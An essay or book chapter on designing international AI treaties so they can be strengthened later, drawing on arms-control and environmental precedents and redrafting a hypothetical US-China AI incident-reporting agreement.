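An end date gives governments a deadline for writing a better treaty, but it can leave them with no treaty if they miss it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in February 2021, days before the original term ran out.

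President Putin offered in 2025 to keep New START's limits for a time after the treaty ended. President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. "If it expires, it expires," he said in January 2026, adding, "We'll do a better agreement" (Salon's *We're at risk of an arms race* (2026)). Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate. He pointed to China's growing arsenal and to Russia's tactical weapons, which New START did not limit (Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026)).

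The two governments have not reached the better agreement. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), a podcast recorded that week, discusses a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, a source told the newspaper Kommersant that the governments were not holding talks on the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* [How the American "better" became the enemy of the good], 2026).

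Trump, Putin and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and Putin said their declaration would not force anyone to comply (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China still wants the United States and Russia to make large cuts before it accepts limits. It has just over 600 warheads, while they have more than 5,000 each (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*).

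Nine months is too short to prove that holding out has failed. New START's end date was also only part of the problem, because inspections had already stopped and a government can usually leave even a permanent treaty. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had no end date, in 2002. But it had to give notice and name the extraordinary events that justified leaving, whereas New START could end without either government doing anything.

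Expiry does less harm when both sides want a successor. The 1972 interim agreement on missile launchers expired in October 1977, and the American and Soviet governments said they would keep observing it while they negotiated the next one.

Drafters can also choose which parts of a treaty expire. If an AI treaty exempted military training runs for three years, and the exemption ended unless members renewed it, a deadlock over renewal would make the treaty stricter. The original ozone protocol used a similar rule for its last cut in CFCs. Governments that wanted the exemption would probably push for a permanent one, but some might accept three years to get a deal.

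Finke proposes setting strict limits first and letting members decide later when to relax them. A cap on training compute would last five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for safely raising it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and upheaval in society. If members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Finke thinks AI moves too fast to do the research first and set limits afterwards, as the ozone convention did.

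Nobody has tried quite this. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified when it would have achieved its purpose and would end. The proposal also has New START's weakness, because a government that wants the cap to end can reject every condition and refuse the extension. Finke suggests the treaty could name a smaller group of members whose agreement would be enough. Developers who expect the cap to end on a known date can also build data centres for that day and concentrate their lobbying on the renewal.

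A member could also leave early, with four months' notice. Finke chose that period so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up, since the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months. Most of the 86 agreements studied by Koremenos and Allison Nau require longer notice, and four months falls at the 28th percentile. A short notice period makes states less afraid to join a strict treaty, but it gives the remaining members little time to prepare for a departure.

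### Reviews and promised protocols

A scheduled review requires members to discuss a treaty's weaknesses but not to act on them. The climate convention's first review led to the Kyoto talks, and its second ended without agreement.

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024), Villalobos and Maas propose a framework convention on AI that is meant to make later steps harder to avoid. It would contain specific duties from the start wherever states already agree, and general ones elsewhere. It would list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps by set dates. It would also set up at least basic verification, which the members' regular conference could develop without a new protocol. Members could get access to one another's markets in return for meeting the standards.

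Villalobos and Maas think this would avoid some common faults of framework conventions. One is that states can read minimum duties as all that is expected of them. Another is that protocols are slow. Kyoto entered into force eleven years after the climate convention did, and the first protocol to the biodiversity convention took ten. Nele Matz-Lück, a legal scholar they cite, explains that governments tend to choose a framework convention because they are already deadlocked, so the protocols will be hard to negotiate too. This is the selection effect again, and better drafting can't remove it.

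The Basel Convention of 1989 is such a hybrid. It set detailed rules for moving hazardous waste between countries, which worked from the beginning, but left the question of who should pay for damage to a later agreement. Governments adopted a protocol on liability in 1999, but a quarter of a century later too few had ratified it for it to enter into force. This is a good reason to put as much as possible into the first text.

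It is uncertain how much a first treaty could include. Villalobos and Maas saw that more governments and experts believed states should prohibit some kinds of AI outright, and they thought a convention could do this immediately. No international agreement on AI so far contains such a ban on the most advanced systems.

A list of protocols with dates is better than a vague promise, but members can miss a date as easily as break a promise. The dates would matter more if missing one had a consequence, such as ending an exemption.

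### Majority votes and tacit acceptance

Members can avoid some deadlocks by voting on technical limits, as the ozone treaty's adjustment procedure allows. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online by If Anyone Builds It to accompany a book against building superintelligence, applies this to compute thresholds. Its fifteen-member council includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. When the treaty's secretariat proposes a new threshold, the council decides by majority if it can't reach consensus within 24 hours. The United States and China could both lose the vote. The agreement by Scher and colleagues gives each of them a veto, which may make them more likely to join but also lets either one block any tightening it dislikes.

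A vote can loosen limits too. Under the annotated draft, the council needs a two-thirds vote to exempt an activity, such as training medical AI, from the compute limit. But a simple majority can raise the limit for everybody if the secretariat proposes it. A group with eight of the fifteen votes could therefore fail to get a narrow exemption and then vote for a higher limit for everybody. The drafters could fix this by requiring a simple majority to lower the limit and a three-quarters vote to raise it.

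The whaling treaty shows that making limits hard to loosen can keep them in place, but can also lead countries to avoid them. In 1982 its members adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling by the required three-quarters majority. Countries that wanted to resume hunting never won the same majority to lift it, and Japan left the treaty in 2019. Norway had objected to the moratorium at the start, as the rules allowed, and went on whaling as a member. States that can't loosen a treaty may leave it or use an opt-out, and for AI the states most likely to do so are the ones whose participation matters most.

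Tacit acceptance deals with the delay after a vote. The international convention on safety at sea sets technical standards for ships. Under its 1960 version, an amendment took effect only once two thirds of the members had accepted it, and governments were slow to reply even when they had no objection. The 1974 version treats silence as consent for most technical rules:

1. Members adopt an amendment by a two-thirds vote.
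2. Each government then has a set period, normally two years and never less than one, in which to object.
3. The amendment fails if more than a third of members object, or if the objectors have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.
4. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for everyone who did not object.

This works well when governments are busy or indifferent. It does little to overcome determined opposition, since a government that objects isn't bound. In shipping, objecting has limited value because a country's ships have to visit ports where other members enforce the new standard. But a country that objected to a lower compute limit could keep training models above the limit at home.

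How easily a treaty can be strengthened depends largely on how many objections it takes to block a change. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes that amendments to the treaty's main text pass if the council recommends them and no member rejects them within 90 days. This would save years of ratification, but every member would keep a veto.

### Leaving the limits to experts

A fixed compute threshold protects less each year as training becomes more efficient, and a diplomatic conference may not meet often enough to keep it up to date. Scholefield and colleagues therefore propose letting public AI safety institutes set the threshold, revise it and decide how to calculate it. The European Union has already given a similar job to its AI Office, as President Biden's 2023 executive order did to the Secretary of Commerce. Proposed revision schedules range from once a year to every couple of months.

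*If Anyone Builds It* proposes letting one official act even faster. If researchers found a training method that made the permitted runs dangerous, the head of the secretariat could lower the threshold the same day. The old threshold would return after thirty days unless a majority of the council approved the change. Because developers would already be observing the lower limit when the council voted, opponents would have to argue for permitting the dangerous runs again.

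Governments may be unwilling to give experts this much power. Finke notes that a council asked to judge the overall risk might care more about extinction and less about unemployment than a member state does, or be more cautious than every member state. States might let experts decide narrower questions, such as whether anybody has built a capable model that testers could not provoke into harmful behaviour. These are easier to answer, but a model could pass the test and still be dangerous in another way.

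The experts may not be independent either. An institute needs close access to a model to evaluate it properly, and governments will probably give that access only to their own institutes. An American institute would then judge American companies, and a Chinese institute would judge Chinese ones. Each would have reason to suspect the other of leniency, and neither would want to be the first to stop its own country's best developer.

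### Duties that start when a danger appears

Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is may still be able to agree on what to do if the danger appears. Suppose a six-month pause would cost each of two countries $50 billion. One government thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will reach some stated level of danger within five years, and the other thinks there is a 2% chance. The sceptical government would refuse to pause now, but it might promise to pause if AI reaches that level, because it would put the expected cost of the promise at only $1 billion. The worried government would get a commitment that it thinks has a 50% chance of taking effect.

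Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that is conditional in this sense. Safety institutes would test models at intervals during development, and a developer would have to pause only if the institutes found an unacceptable risk. The proposal doesn't settle what happens when the institutes are unsure. It says they should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, but requiring a finding of unacceptable risk before a pause puts that burden on the institutes. Uncertain cases could be common. Britain's institute has said that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe, and a model that can answer hard biology questions may not be able to help an amateur make a weapon.

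Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, suggests first deciding what result would persuade a government to act, then designing a test for it. One such test would be a randomised trial of whether people without training could make a biological weapon with a model's help. A treaty could name tests like this before anybody knows which country's model will fail them. Otherwise, the sceptical government in the example might find reasons to doubt the evidence once a pause was about to cost it $50 billion.

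A trigger can also come too late. *If Anyone Builds It* advises against first steps that only keep open the option of stopping AI research later, because the situation may not become much clearer in time. If it doesn't, a conditional duty may never start, or may start after someone has built the system it was meant to prevent.

Some triggers for changing a treaty's limits give people a reason to tamper with the evidence. Finke considers relaxing limits after a period without AI incidents, and points out that someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an incident. A treaty that tightened limits after an incident would give companies a similar reason to hide one.

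### Redrafting an incident agreement

An agreement to report AI incidents is about as weak as an AI treaty can be, so it is a useful test of how much drafting can do to make a treaty easier to strengthen. The first version below is invented, but it is about as ambitious as the channel the American and Chinese governments announced in September 2026.

| Clause | First version | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
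| Purpose | To reduce the dangers of AI | To share information about incidents; the agreement sets no limit on AI development |
| What to report | Serious incidents, as each government sees fit | Every event on an attached list, within 72 hours |
| Companies | Nothing | Each government must require large developers to report listed events to it |
| Changing the list | Both governments must agree | A joint panel proposes additions, which apply after 90 days unless a government objects publicly; both must agree to remove anything |
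| Checking | Nothing | Each government may ask written questions; their yearly meeting can add site visits |
| Grave events | Nothing | Both governments must meet within 14 days and declare their largest training runs |
| Review | When convenient | Every year, with declaration of AI chips on the first agenda |
| Duration | Unlimited, with 30 days' notice | Three years, renewed automatically unless a government gives six months' notice |

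The purpose clause is meant for voters. In the experiments on climate policy, support for a large measure recovered when people learned how little a small one would do. Ministers might still announce a breakthrough, but journalists and opponents could quote the clause in response.

A list of incidents that must be reported makes omissions easier to see. It might begin with AI agents that break into outside computers, thefts of advanced models, and models that copy themselves without permission. If one government discovers a listed incident that the other did not report, it can point to a definite violation. If the treaty instead required reports of "serious" incidents, the other government could say that it had not considered the incident serious.

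The duty on companies probably matters most, because a government can't report incidents it doesn't know about. Scholefield and colleagues also expect reports of real harm to raise public awareness and build support for stronger measures, so this clause could create some of the political will that a later treaty would need. The public would have to hear about the incidents for that to happen, so the redraft could require a yearly public summary, though governments would want to leave out anything that embarrassed them or helped attackers.

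Majority voting is no use between two governments, so the redraft uses tacit acceptance to change the list. Either government can still block an addition, but it must object openly within 90 days, so a proposal can't disappear from the agenda. If other countries joined later, members could agree that blocking an addition requires objections from a third of them.

The clause on checking starts with a basic system that members can expand, as Villalobos and Maas advise. The first step is written questions, which cost almost nothing. If the answers prove reliable, the governments might allow visits to the site of an incident, and their officials would get some practice before any treaty required inspectors in data centres.

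The clause on grave events is the riskiest, because a government may decide not to report an incident if it knows that reporting will oblige it to reveal its largest training runs. The redraft limits this problem by putting the same duty on both countries and by asking for a declaration, which is much less burdensome than a pause. It could also let either government invoke the clause with its own evidence, so that hiding an incident would not reliably avoid the duty. A stricter consequence, such as an automatic pause, would fit better in a later treaty with inspections.

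Automatic renewal avoids New START's problem, since the agreement continues if nobody acts. But a government content with weak terms then never faces a deadline. Pressure to strengthen the terms has to come from the yearly review instead, and the review can't force anyone to agree.

The duration and review clauses have a precedent. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to prevent dangerous incidents between their navies at sea. It ran for three-year terms that renewed automatically, and it required yearly meetings. Within a year the two governments added a protocol that barred their warships from simulating attacks on each other's civilian ships. Officers from the two navies kept meeting through some of the worst years of the Cold War, and the agreement outlasted the Soviet Union, but it never led to limits on the size of either navy.
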